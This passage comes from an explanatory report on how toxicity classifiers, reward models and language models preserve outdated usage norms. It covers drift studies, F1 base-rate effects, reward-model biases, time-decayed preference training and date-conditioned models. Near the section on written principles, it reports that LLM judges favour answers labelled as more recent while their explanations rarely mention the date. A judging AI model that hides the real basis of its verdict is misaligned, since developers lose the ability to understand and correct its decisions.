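Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. Flagging newly accepted uses lowers precision, and missing newly offensive ones lowers recall. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Researchers can calculate F1 for the harmless posts in the same way, and macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

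Suppose a classifier flags 80% of hateful posts and, by mistake, 10% of harmless ones. Its scores on two sets of 100 posts would be:

| | 40 hateful posts | 10 hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 32 | 8 |
| Hateful posts missed | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1, hateful posts | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| F1, harmless posts | 0.89 | 0.94 |
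| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

A classifier can make errors at the same rate on two test sets but have a much lower F1 on hateful posts in the second, because the second has fewer hateful posts to find and more harmless ones to flag by mistake. A falling F1 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has gone out of date, unless the share of hateful posts stayed the same. Recall and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless posts flagged) don't depend on how common hateful posts are.

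### New topics or new standards?

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), a study of comments on a German newspaper's website, distinguishes two causes of decline in a classifier's performance. In "real" drift, the moderators' standard changes, so the same comment would get a different decision. This is a change in p(y|X), the probability of a label y given the text X. In "virtual" drift, the standard stays the same and only the mix of comments, p(X), changes.

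A change in usage norms is real drift. New topics, new targets of abuse or a smaller share of abusive comments are virtual drift, which Justen and colleagues consider more likely in comment moderation. They also distinguish gradual drift, which lowers a classifier's performance over months or years, from abrupt drift, which causes a sudden drop.

They knew of only one earlier study that had measured such a decline for abusive language. Florio and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, mostly about immigration, and tested them on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, F1 on hateful tweets fell by 0.227 for the neural network and by 0.284 for the simpler classifier.

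Hateful tweets made up 32.5% of the September sample but only 8.6% of the February one. If the neural network had kept its September error rates, this smaller share alone would have lowered its F1 from 0.56 to about 0.32, close to its actual February score of 0.33. For the simpler classifier, the same calculation gives 0.25, against an actual score of 0.26. The drop in F1 is therefore almost no evidence that the classifiers had gone out of date.

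A comparison on the February tweets alone is more convincing. The same kind of network, trained on a similar number of tweets from the preceding five months, scored 0.43 on them. The newer training data helped, probably because it shared more topics with the February tweets. January's tweets, for instance, were dominated by a dispute over a rescue ship that Italy would not let into its ports.

### The German newspaper

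Justen and colleagues had 256,173 comments from November 2018 to June 2020, including the 16,850 that the newspaper's moderators had refused to publish. They trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period. On other comments from the last eight months, the first classifier had an overall F1 of 0.590 and the second had 0.632.

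The difference was clearest when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Between February and March 2020, the score of the classifier with first-year data dropped from 0.593 to 0.525, while the other classifier's score rose slightly, from 0.636 to 0.642. This is good evidence of abrupt drift, because both scores would have dropped if the March comments had simply been harder to classify.

The cause of the longer decline is less clear. From November to June, the score fell by 0.18 for the classifier trained on first-year data and by 0.12 for the one trained on mixed data, so as much as two-thirds of the first classifier's decline may be unrelated to the age of its training data. Age probably explains some of that two-thirds too, because only about a third of the mixed data came from the last eight months. The researchers also balanced accepted and rejected comments across the whole collection, not within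 each month, so changes in the share of rejected comments may have affected the monthly scores.

In another experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later comments but hardly at all on earlier ones. They suggest this is because news stories build on older ones, so later comments still contain much of the earlier vocabulary. *ParsHate* (2026), however, tested models on Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 and found that those trained on recent posts did worse on older ones. Training on tweets from all the years made models more robust. An operator therefore can't assume that a classifier trained on recent data will work well on an archive.

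One word new to the German comments, "corona", appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in the next two months. Other new words included the German for "mask requirement" and "panic buying". None of these words is newly offensive. The moderators judged each comment when it came in, so any change in their standards would have affected the labels, but the study cannot separate the effect of such a change from that of the new topics.

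### Twenty models and six years of posts

*Hatevolution*, published in June 2025, tested 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and two commercial moderation services. The researchers asked for one of two labels, "respectful" or "toxic", and gave no examples. The first experiment used 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022.

GPT-4o had the best average macro F1, at 0.71. But its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 on harmless posts stayed between about 0.74 and 0.76. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts, but they got better on harmless ones. The researchers argue that the models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, so they fail to recognise newer insults.

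GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, after the last post in the test, so changes in language after training can't explain its decline. It could still have learned too much from older text, which may also be why some models write outdated terms, but there is a simpler explanation for the scores.

FLAN-T5-small never correctly flagged a hateful post in any year. If a model labels every post harmless, its F1 on harmless posts is 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share of posts that are harmless. FLAN-T5-small's score rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, which implies that the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29%. The scores for OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged very few posts, give nearly the same estimate.

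If GPT-4o's error rates had stayed at their 2017 level, that change alone would have lowered its F1 on hateful posts from 0.76 to about 0.63, four-fifths of the fall. Recall, the share of hateful posts a model catches, can be estimated from the two F1 scores for each year. It was about 80% for GPT-4o in both 2017 and 2022. For mT0-large, the paper's example, it was about 48% in 2017 and 49% in 2022. If these models had been missing newer insults, their recall should have dropped.

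GPT-4o's false-alarm rate seems to have risen from about 30% to 36%, but a six-point difference could easily be chance. Its 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, half of them harmless.

The posts are also poor evidence of changes in English. Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) collected them for *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* from forums connected with Singapore and its neighbours, and filtered out English. About 92% of the 15,000 comments are in Indonesian or Malay. The "English version" used in *Hatevolution* is apparently a Google Translate version of the collection that Haber and colleagues made for one of their own tests. If so, a word like "gammon" could appear as an insult only if Google Translate produced it.

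Haber and colleagues labelled "online attacks", a broader category than hate speech. About 71% of the attacks were on an individual and 9% on a social group, so the test mostly measured recognition of personal insults. Fourteen annotators, mostly Indonesian and all under 40, applied one set of written guidelines to posts from every year. All the labelling took place after the last posts had appeared in August 2022. Because the labels reflect a single standard, the experiment could not have detected a change in norms.

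### Sentences with new words

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one had a familiar word where the other had a new word or phrase from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling" or "long covid". The swap was not supposed to change the meaning, so a reliable model should have given both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Some models never changed their label, but most of these gave every sentence in the experiment the same label, so they were no better.

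These changes show that the models are sensitive to wording, but not that the newness of the words caused the changes, because the experiment didn't test replacing one familiar word with another. Such replacements might have changed just as many labels.

GPT-3.5-turbo allows a rough check of whether unfamiliar words are the problem, because its training data ended in September 2021. If they were, it should have changed its label more often for words from 2022 than for words from 2020. The rate was 12.4% for both years, and 21.8% for 2021. On average, the models changed their labels least often (5.3%) for existing words with new meanings, the group most similar to "gammon", compared with 6.4% to 6.5% for newly formed words and phrases.

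### Do ordinary benchmarks predict these results?

The researchers also ranked the models on four ordinary benchmarks without dates and compared these rankings with those from the two experiments. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The eight correlations they report range from −0.31 to 0.19. They base their claim that fixed benchmarks become unreliable on these figures.

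All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. With 20 models, an interval excludes zero only if the correlation is beyond about ±0.38, so the reported figures are compatible with a modest positive relationship, a negative one or none. According to the paper, the fixed benchmarks hardly agree with each other either. Their average correlation is 0.36, but that includes one pair at 0.86, and the other five pairs average about 0.26.

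More seriously, the reported correlations do not match the scores printed in the paper. Ranking the 20 models by their printed macro F1 scores gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the fixed benchmarks and the yearly posts, and 0.57 to 0.68 between the fixed benchmarks and the sentences with new words. The paper reports a correlation of 0.39 between two of the fixed benchmarks, HateCheck and Dynabench, but their printed scores give 0.93. The reported correlations were probably miscalculated.

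In the published scores, models that did well on ordinary benchmarks also tended to do well on the dated posts. *Hatevolution* therefore provides little support for the claim that its fixed benchmarks lead people to choose the wrong models. Old benchmarks may still not be reliable, since none of these tests contained a known change of norm.

### Relabelling the same posts

To isolate a change in norms, researchers would need to have the same community relabel the same posts years later. This separates real drift from virtual drift by keeping the posts (X) fixed and measuring only the change in their labels (y). Researchers could then compare a frozen classifier's original output with both sets of labels.

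In the earlier set of 100 posts, 40 were hateful, and the classifier flagged 38 posts, six of them by mistake. Suppose that eight years later the community no longer objects to five of the 32 hateful posts the classifier correctly flagged. It now objects to ten posts it used to accept, only one of which the classifier flagged. The classifier's output hasn't changed, but its precision falls from 0.84 to 0.74 and its recall from 0.80 to 0.62. New topics can't explain the drop, because the posts are the same.

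No published study seems to have compared hate speech labels for the same posts across years. The closest is *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), which compared them across English-speaking countries. On average, labels from any two countries matched 79% of the time. To check whether the mismatches were just ordinary disagreement between individuals, the researchers formed random groups of annotators 100,000 times. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for the random groups. The same test would work for labels from two dates, with random groups drawn from the raters of both dates.

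The raters at the two dates would have to be comparable. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that people over 60 tended to rate comments as more offensive than middle-aged people did, and that Black participants gave significantly higher offensiveness ratings than any other racial group.

Bringing back the same raters would remove such differences but could miss part of the change. Norms also change because younger people with different views join a community, as the age gap over "Negro" in the 1979–80 survey suggests. A fresh sample with the same mix of ages would better measure the community's norm. Researchers could also bring back some of the original raters to see how much individuals had changed.

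Researchers relabelling old posts would also need to know how often people change their answers for no lasting reason. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites earlier findings that judgements of abusive language shift from one labelling session to the next. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reported knowing of no earlier hate-speech project that had checked whether annotators gave the same post the same label twice. A relabelling study should therefore have some posts labelled twice within a few weeks. If 10% of labels changed over those weeks and 15% over eight years, the study would need about 700 posts for each interval to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

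Researchers should instruct raters to judge each post as if it had appeared on the day they rate it, since some might otherwise make allowances for its age. They should also give raters the same information about the author and setting at both dates, especially for reclaimed slurs.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* used 24,783 English tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, labelled as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The dataset had no record of how its raters' accuracy changed over time, so the researchers simulated the change. It could be measured instead by having people similar to the original raters label the tweets again. An operator could do the same on a smaller scale by setting aside a few hundred posts, having a comparable panel label them each year, and checking whether the classifier's recall or false-alarm rate had changed.

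## Do reward models hold old norms in place?

An operator can replace an outdated toxicity classifier without changing the assistant. The effects of an outdated reward model are harder to undo, because training has already built its preferences into the assistant's weights. In theory, the reward model can keep a term in use long after raters have come to reject it, and can bring the term back in a newer assistant.

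### From comparisons to scores

Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in September 2026. The developer starts with a model that can already follow users' requests, then uses the reward model's scores to train it further.

The usual way to connect an answer's score, r, with the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

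Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. During fitting, the developer adjusts the reward model until the probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose two answers differ only in that one uses term A and the other term B, and 70% of raters prefer A. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It contains no record of when or why the raters chose. Raters generally work from a developer's guidelines, so the majority may reflect an instruction rather than their own usage.

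### From scores to words

When training the language model, the developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when two answers are compared:

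odds of a over b after training = odds before training × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With β = 0.5, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by about 5.4. A model that started at even odds writes A about 84% of the time, although only 70% of raters preferred it. At β = 1 the model would match the raters' 70%, and at smaller values it favors A more than they do.

Now suppose the norm changes and 80% of raters prefer B. The correct gap is then ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, which would make the assistant 16 times as likely to write B as A. But the stored gap is still 0.85, and the frozen assistant still writes A 84% of the time.

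Reusing an old reward model saves a developer from paying for new comparisons, but it can bring back the old preference in a new model pretrained on recent text.

| New model's use of A before preference training | After training with the old reward model | After training with a reward model fitted to current raters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 6% |
| 20% | 58% | 2% |
| 10% | 38% | Under 1% |

In the second row, recent text had already made B the usual term, but preference training reversed this. B stays in the majority only if the new model used it more than about 84% of the time before preference training.

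These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, and a reward model scores whole answers, so the gap between two terms can vary from one sentence to another. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the language model moves away from the answers used to fit it. A newly pretrained model may write answers quite different from those from the start. If term B hardly appeared in the old comparisons, its score is close to a guess, and reusing the reward model could have less predictable effects than the table suggests.

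Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO is derived from the same formulas, so old comparisons have the same effect.

### How real reward models score words for people

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments a model processes, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

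A small reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 seems to penalise naming Black people much more than using an outdated word for them. It gave "negroes" one of its lowest scores, −9.63, but "blacks" scored −9.25. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap means a preference of only about 59% for "blacks". The highest score was 4.56, for "LOVE". In a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.2, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score.

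No name for a group is a sensible answer to that question, so the researchers also compared the models with people. They used data from a website where 12,515 visitors had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The visitors' choices placed "Black people" about 203rd of roughly 7,500 items, while the reward models placed it 6,591st on average. The visitors were not a representative sample, but the difference is very large. Christian and colleagues suggest that it arises because names of groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject. They could not test this because developers document their training data poorly. If they are right, preference training may lead an assistant to avoid mentioning some groups at all, which would not show up in a count of old and new terms.

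The researchers also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after allowing for how positive or negative each word was. The effect was statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question, in two for "best thing" and in eight for "worst thing". A recently adopted term is usually rarer in pretraining text than the term it replaces, so this bias could favour the old term even if raters had no preference.

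The researchers suspected that the bias came from pretraining, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) later found support for the general idea in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, and the Gemma versions did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The gap narrowed early in training and then stabilised. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and after that many, reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two.

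The 2026 study didn't compare older and newer base models, or older and newer terms. But if a preference for "success" can survive training on tens of thousands of comparisons, a preference for an old term might survive the few hundred that involve it. A developer who collects new comparisons but uses them to train an old base model may therefore only partly correct the preference.

The wording of the user's prompt can also affect a reward model's scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested identical answers while changing only the demographic description in the prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2, a current reward model, systematically scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples in which reward models changed their choice between two answers after the text was rewritten in African American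 Language.

All of these studies tested reward models at one point in time. No published study seems to have tracked a reward model's scores for competing terms through a real change of norm, so no one seems to have directly measured how long reward models preserve old terms. The ten models in the 2025 study would be a good starting point. All were on a public leaderboard by 14 January 2025, six days before the order that renamed the Gulf of Mexico for federal purposes. Researchers could compare how these models score "Gulf of Mexico" and "Gulf of America" with how reward models trained on comparisons made by federal staff after the change score them.

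### Giving recent comparisons more weight

Developers can also mix comparisons from different years. If 70% of the old comparisons favour A and 80% of the new ones favour B, the majority for A disappears only when new comparisons make up 40% of the total.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose reducing the weight of each comparison as it ages. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every time step. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps. Suppose a developer has 100 equal batches of comparisons, one per time step, and the norm changed after the 80th. Without weighting, 60% of the data favour A. With weighting, the last 20 batches carry about 65% of the weight, and support for A falls to 38%. The model would learn to prefer B, although less strongly than current raters do.

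The researchers tested the method on Llama 2, with artificial changes in preference. In one experiment, they shifted answers to an international opinion survey from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over 100 steps. The models then had to identify the preferred answer to new questions at the final step. Non-stationary DPO was right more than 60% of the time, and ordinary methods about 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt, instead of using non-stationary DPO, made no meaningful difference.

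In another experiment, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. The weighted method beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When the switch reversed 70% or fewer, the two methods performed about equally well. A change in one term would affect a tiny share of a general dataset, so a developer looking only at overall accuracy would probably see no benefit from the weighting. The developer would need a separate test of comparisons about that term.

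The right value of γ depends on how fast preferences change, which a developer rarely knows. In a third experiment, on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues set γ using the known date of the change. The same γ applies to every comparison, including those about arithmetic or clear writing, where old judgements are still good. This may do little harm, since Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on data without any change.

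They also proved an upper limit on the method's error for a simple class of models. The limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. A developer would therefore need sixteen times as much data to halve the limit, compared with four times as much for standard methods with fixed preferences.

Weighting helps only if someone keeps collecting comparisons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an assistant's estimate of a user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values at each step. If those values change at a steady rate, the update rule implies that the estimate trails them by 1/λ steps, or ten steps when λ is 0.1. A reward model that nobody refits corresponds to λ = 0, so it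 falls further behind at every step.

Other research on repeated preference training aims to preserve old preferences, which is a problem when the model needs to drop one. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a training objective with a term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) store some comparisons from each round of training and replay them later. Their method weights each comparison by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model currently assigns to the recorded preference.

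This weighting would work badly for a term whose acceptability had reversed. Suppose the model has correctly learned to prefer B with a probability of 80%, and an old comparison that favours A comes up again. Then p is 0.2 and the weight is 0.64. If the model had never learned the new norm and still preferred A at 80%, the weight would be only 0.04. The method would therefore give the most weight to the comparisons that the model was right to abandon. Li and colleagues tested it on six datasets covering areas such as helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy, but not on a reversed norm. A developer could avoid the problem by deleting comparisons about the changed term from the store, but only after noticing the change.

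### Has the preference changed, or only the answer?

Raters sometimes give a different answer without having changed their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a new order.

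The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly all the characteristics favoured the same patient.

The researchers then trained models to predict the choices. They compared 147 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both relatively stable with 153 people for whom both were relatively unstable. Models trained on one person's choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices.

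Random answers alone would produce some of that difference, because no model can predict them. For the unstable group, errors also became more frequent as more choices separated the test data from the training data, which is better evidence of real change. This increase was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

When raters choose between two terms, random changes in their answers should weaken a majority preference without reversing it. If 70% of raters prefer term A but every rater gives the opposite answer 20% of the time, 62% of the recorded choices still favour A, and the gap between the two terms' rewards shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. A drop to 20% of recorded choices favouring A would need another explanation, such as a changed norm or a different group of raters.

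Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow people's earlier preferences, their later ones, a combination or neither when their answers change. They argue that it depends on why the answers changed. Some participants relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and finds that each either is too cautious to be practical or may fail to prevent undesirable influence on people.

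Terms are probably an easier case than kidneys, because whether a word is polite depends on how people take it now. New writing should therefore usually follow the latest settled preference. But a developer who gave almost all the weight to the latest week of comparisons could teach an assistant a usage from a brief surge, like the r-word's return on X, before knowing whether it would last or who had accepted it. The kidney study lasted days, so it can't show how raters' preferences about words or anything else change over years.

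Quick comparisons also capture only a rater's first judgement of an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that people's judgements may change once they have acted on the answer. For example, a rater might approve a term in a draft letter and learn that it was outdated only when the recipient objects.

### Would written principles be easier to update?

Developers can replace many human comparisons with AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers. In Constitutional AI, the best-known version, the comparisons follow written principles. If a norm changes, the developer can edit a principle, have the judging model relabel the stored comparisons and refit the reward model without recruiting human raters. But the developer still has to retrain the assistant, because editing the principle doesn't change the assistant's weights.

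The judging model also has a training cut-off. Suppose the principle says to prefer the name the WHO recommends, and the judging model's data ended in October 2022. It would choose "monkeypox" over "mpox", and could do so more consistently than human raters would. If it chose the old name in 95% of comparisons, the reward gap would be 2.94. With β = 0.5, training would then multiply the odds of the old name by 361, compared with 5.4 for the divided human raters in the earlier example. A principle that names "mpox" avoids this error, but somebody has to notice each change and add it to the principles.

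Telling the judging model which answer is newer could introduce a different error. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one answer as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, then swapped the labels. On a creative writing dataset, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards whichever answer had the 2025 label, and Gemini's by 4%. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found strong effects of this kind in most of the models it tested, and the models' explanations rarely mentioned the date. An answer with old vocabulary and a recent label could therefore win, and a developer who read only the explanations would probably not find out why.

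Putting the new norm in the reward model's input, without changing its weights, would take even less work. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used prompts to try to steer seven open reward models towards the views of particular groups, and found no evidence that this overcame the models' social biases. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers people's preferences from example comparisons in its input. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that the examples should also include how long people took to decide, because a quick choice suggests a stronger preference. With that information, the method adapted better to changed preferences in simulations and on data from real human decisions. To use it for a term, a developer would still need current comparisons from the community concerned, along with response times, which most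 stored preference datasets probably lack.

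## Does telling a model the date help?

Developers can attach the date of writing to every text a language model is trained on, so that the model learns how vocabulary depends on time, or they can train it on undated text and name a date in the prompt. Naming a date adds one line to the prompt, but it helps only to the extent that the model has learned which words belong to which years.

In the earlier corpus of three periods, a model that ignored dates used the new term 38% of the time. If a model trained on the same documents learned perfectly how usage depends on date, it would match the writers of each period, using the term 90% of the time when given a recent date and 10% of the time when given an old one.

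### Putting a date in front of every text

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained T5, a Google model that learns by filling gaps in text, on sentences labeled by year. They split a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018 into sentences. In each sentence they hid a name or a date, added a prefix such as "year: 2014", and trained the model to restore the missing words from the sentence and the year together. Users of the trained model write the same kind of prefix, and the model fills the gap for that year.

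The researchers tested a date prefix on statements whose correct completion changes over time, such as the club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for (Real Madrid in 2012, Juventus in 2019). They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct one. For the years 2010 to 2018, a model trained without dates scored 28.1. Nine models, one for each year, scored 28.5, and a single model with the prefix scored 29.6. The prefix helped more in the largest version, which had 11 billion weights, and not at all in the smallest.

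Dhingra and colleagues attribute the gain to less averaging. Without dates, the training text contains several answers to the same question, and the model often gives the most newsworthy one. For the head of New York City's government in 2016, the undated model gave Michael Bloomberg, while the dated model correctly gave Bill de Blasio. The undated model apparently wasn't given the year in these questions, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training with dates from the benefit of mentioning the year. The models are also five years old and small by present standards. The test covered facts rather than terms, though an undated model that mixes old and new terms makes much the same mistake.

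Dated training needs correct dates, which news articles usually have but web pages often lack. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the date of a web crawl often differs from the date of writing, so text filed under a recent year can include much older pages. If a quarter of the text labelled "recent" in the three-period corpus were old, the new term's share under that label would fall from 90% to 70%, and even a model that learned this perfectly would write the new term only 70% of the time.

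### Predicting the date from the words

Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2022), in *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, also put a date in front of each text, but they sometimes hid the date itself. Their model, TempoBERT, is a version of BERT, an older Google model that fills gaps. It treats each period as a special word in its vocabulary and learns two kinds of prediction:

P(hidden word | date, other words) and P(date | all the words)

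The same model can therefore fill in a missing word as a writer from a given year would, or estimate a sentence's date. On single sentences from the *New York Times*, it picked the right decade out of four 52.7% of the time and the right year out of forty 9.2% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% and 2.5%. An ordinary BERT trained to date sentences did slightly better. If newer models have similar difficulty, they will rarely be able to identify from a short prompt which period's vocabulary the user wants, so the user will have to name the period.

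TempoBERT can also help find words whose use has changed. One method takes sentences that contain a word from two periods, has the model estimate the probability of each period, and averages the difference between the two probabilities. A score near 0 means the sentences could come from either period. On 97 words from a Liverpool football forum, TempoBERT's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with members' ratings of how much each word had changed between 2011–13 and 2017. The best earlier method had a correlation of 0.49. TempoBERT had no clear advantage on English texts a century or more apart, probably because general differences in style make such old sentences easy to date whatever word they contain. A high score means that a word's use has changed, but the change may not involve its acceptability.

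Rosin and Radinsky (2022), in *Temporal Attention for Language Models*, built the date into the model's attention mechanism, which decides how much each word influences the model's reading of every other word. Normally each word has two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k, and the influence of one word on another grows with the product q·k. Rosin and Radinsky add a learned list t for the date. When all the words in a text share one date, their formula amounts, apart from scaling, to

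score = (q·t) × (t·k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Zoom" has the query (1, 3) and "meeting" has the key (2, 2). If the vector for 2015 is (1, 0), it selects the first number of each, so the score is 1 × 2 = 2. If the vector for 2021 is (0, 1), it selects the second, so the score is 3 × 2 = 6. "Meeting" therefore has more influence on the model's representation of "Zoom" in a text from 2021 than in one from 2015.

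The researchers ranked words by how much their meaning had changed over roughly a century or more. For German, the ranking's correlation with human judgements was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the best earlier method and 0.58 for TempoBERT. For English, it was 0.52, compared with 0.47 for TempoBERT, but the English test had only 37 words, so the margin of error is roughly 0.25 either way. Neither study had a model write anything, so they offer no direct evidence about which terms a model would choose.

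### Models that stop at a date

More recent projects keep the model from using text written after the date in question. Faro and colleagues divided web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices and trained a small model on each. For a question about 2018, their system leaves out every model whose slice ends after 2018 and combines the predictions of the rest. On about 10,000 questions with changing answers, the better versions were about 3% more accurate than ordinary models of similar total size. On eight general tests, the best version averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for one model trained on all the text.

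This design prevents the model from using later knowledge, but outdated terms come from too much earlier text. Suppose a new term's share in the six slices is 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. The simplest version gives every permitted expert equal weight, so it would use the new term 50% of the time for a question dated 2024. Other versions learn the weights and could favour the latest expert, but the researchers did not test this on terms.

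Other developers train a whole model only on text from before a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish from before 1918, describes several such families, including ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which have a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Their makers wanted to test forecasts with models whose training data couldn't include the outcome. A yearly series would also suit research on usage norms, because researchers could give each version the same sentence and see when the preferred term changed.

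The largest of these models were trained on older text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Both groups found that some later text had got into their training data. Talkie can produce some information about the United Nations, and TypewriterLM produced an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that answer to a long-running publication that the library had filed under the year it began.

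Similar errors affect other collections. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese, mentions another developer who found eighteenth-century editing in 19% of documents supposedly written before 1424. Later facts are easy to test for, but Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could also have leaked in and would be much harder to detect. Leaked values would matter more than leaked facts to someone studying which words people considered polite.

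Post-training can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and after this training a smaller version answered in numbered lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by limiting TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A term coined in 1961 therefore can't appear in an example answer unless the source is misdated.

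### Dates beyond the training data

If a prompt gives a date after the training cut-off, the model has to extrapolate. This can work for a gradual change. If a new term had reached 50% of usage at the cut-off on an S-curve with k = 0.5, a model that had learned the curve would write it 73% of the time for a date two years later. But the extrapolation would be wrong for a term that stops spreading, as "African American" did.

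A model cannot extrapolate to a word that nobody has used yet. When Dhingra and colleagues tested their models on 2019 and 2020, none could predict the facts that had changed after training. The date prefix improved the scores for those years only because it helped the models carry unchanged facts forward. A model would likewise miss a new coinage such as "mpox", a decree such as the one renaming the Gulf of Mexico, or a reversal such as the r-word's return on X, whatever date was in the prompt.

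Models have trouble with the timing of change even within the years their data cover. Daryani and colleagues named the survey year in their prompts and checked whether each model moved a country's values in the right direction at the right time. They compared each model's steps from one period to the next with the same steps in shuffled order. Shuffling would make little difference if a model had learned only the general drift towards secular values and self-expression, and it made little difference for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus in the main test. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better with the correct order than with the shuffled one, and only Gemini 3.6 Flash did better with the correct order in every version of the test. All four models also exaggerated the movement of the four countries that had hardly changed. A model that had learned a similar general rule about euphemisms might replace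 a term such as "deaf" that its community wants to keep.

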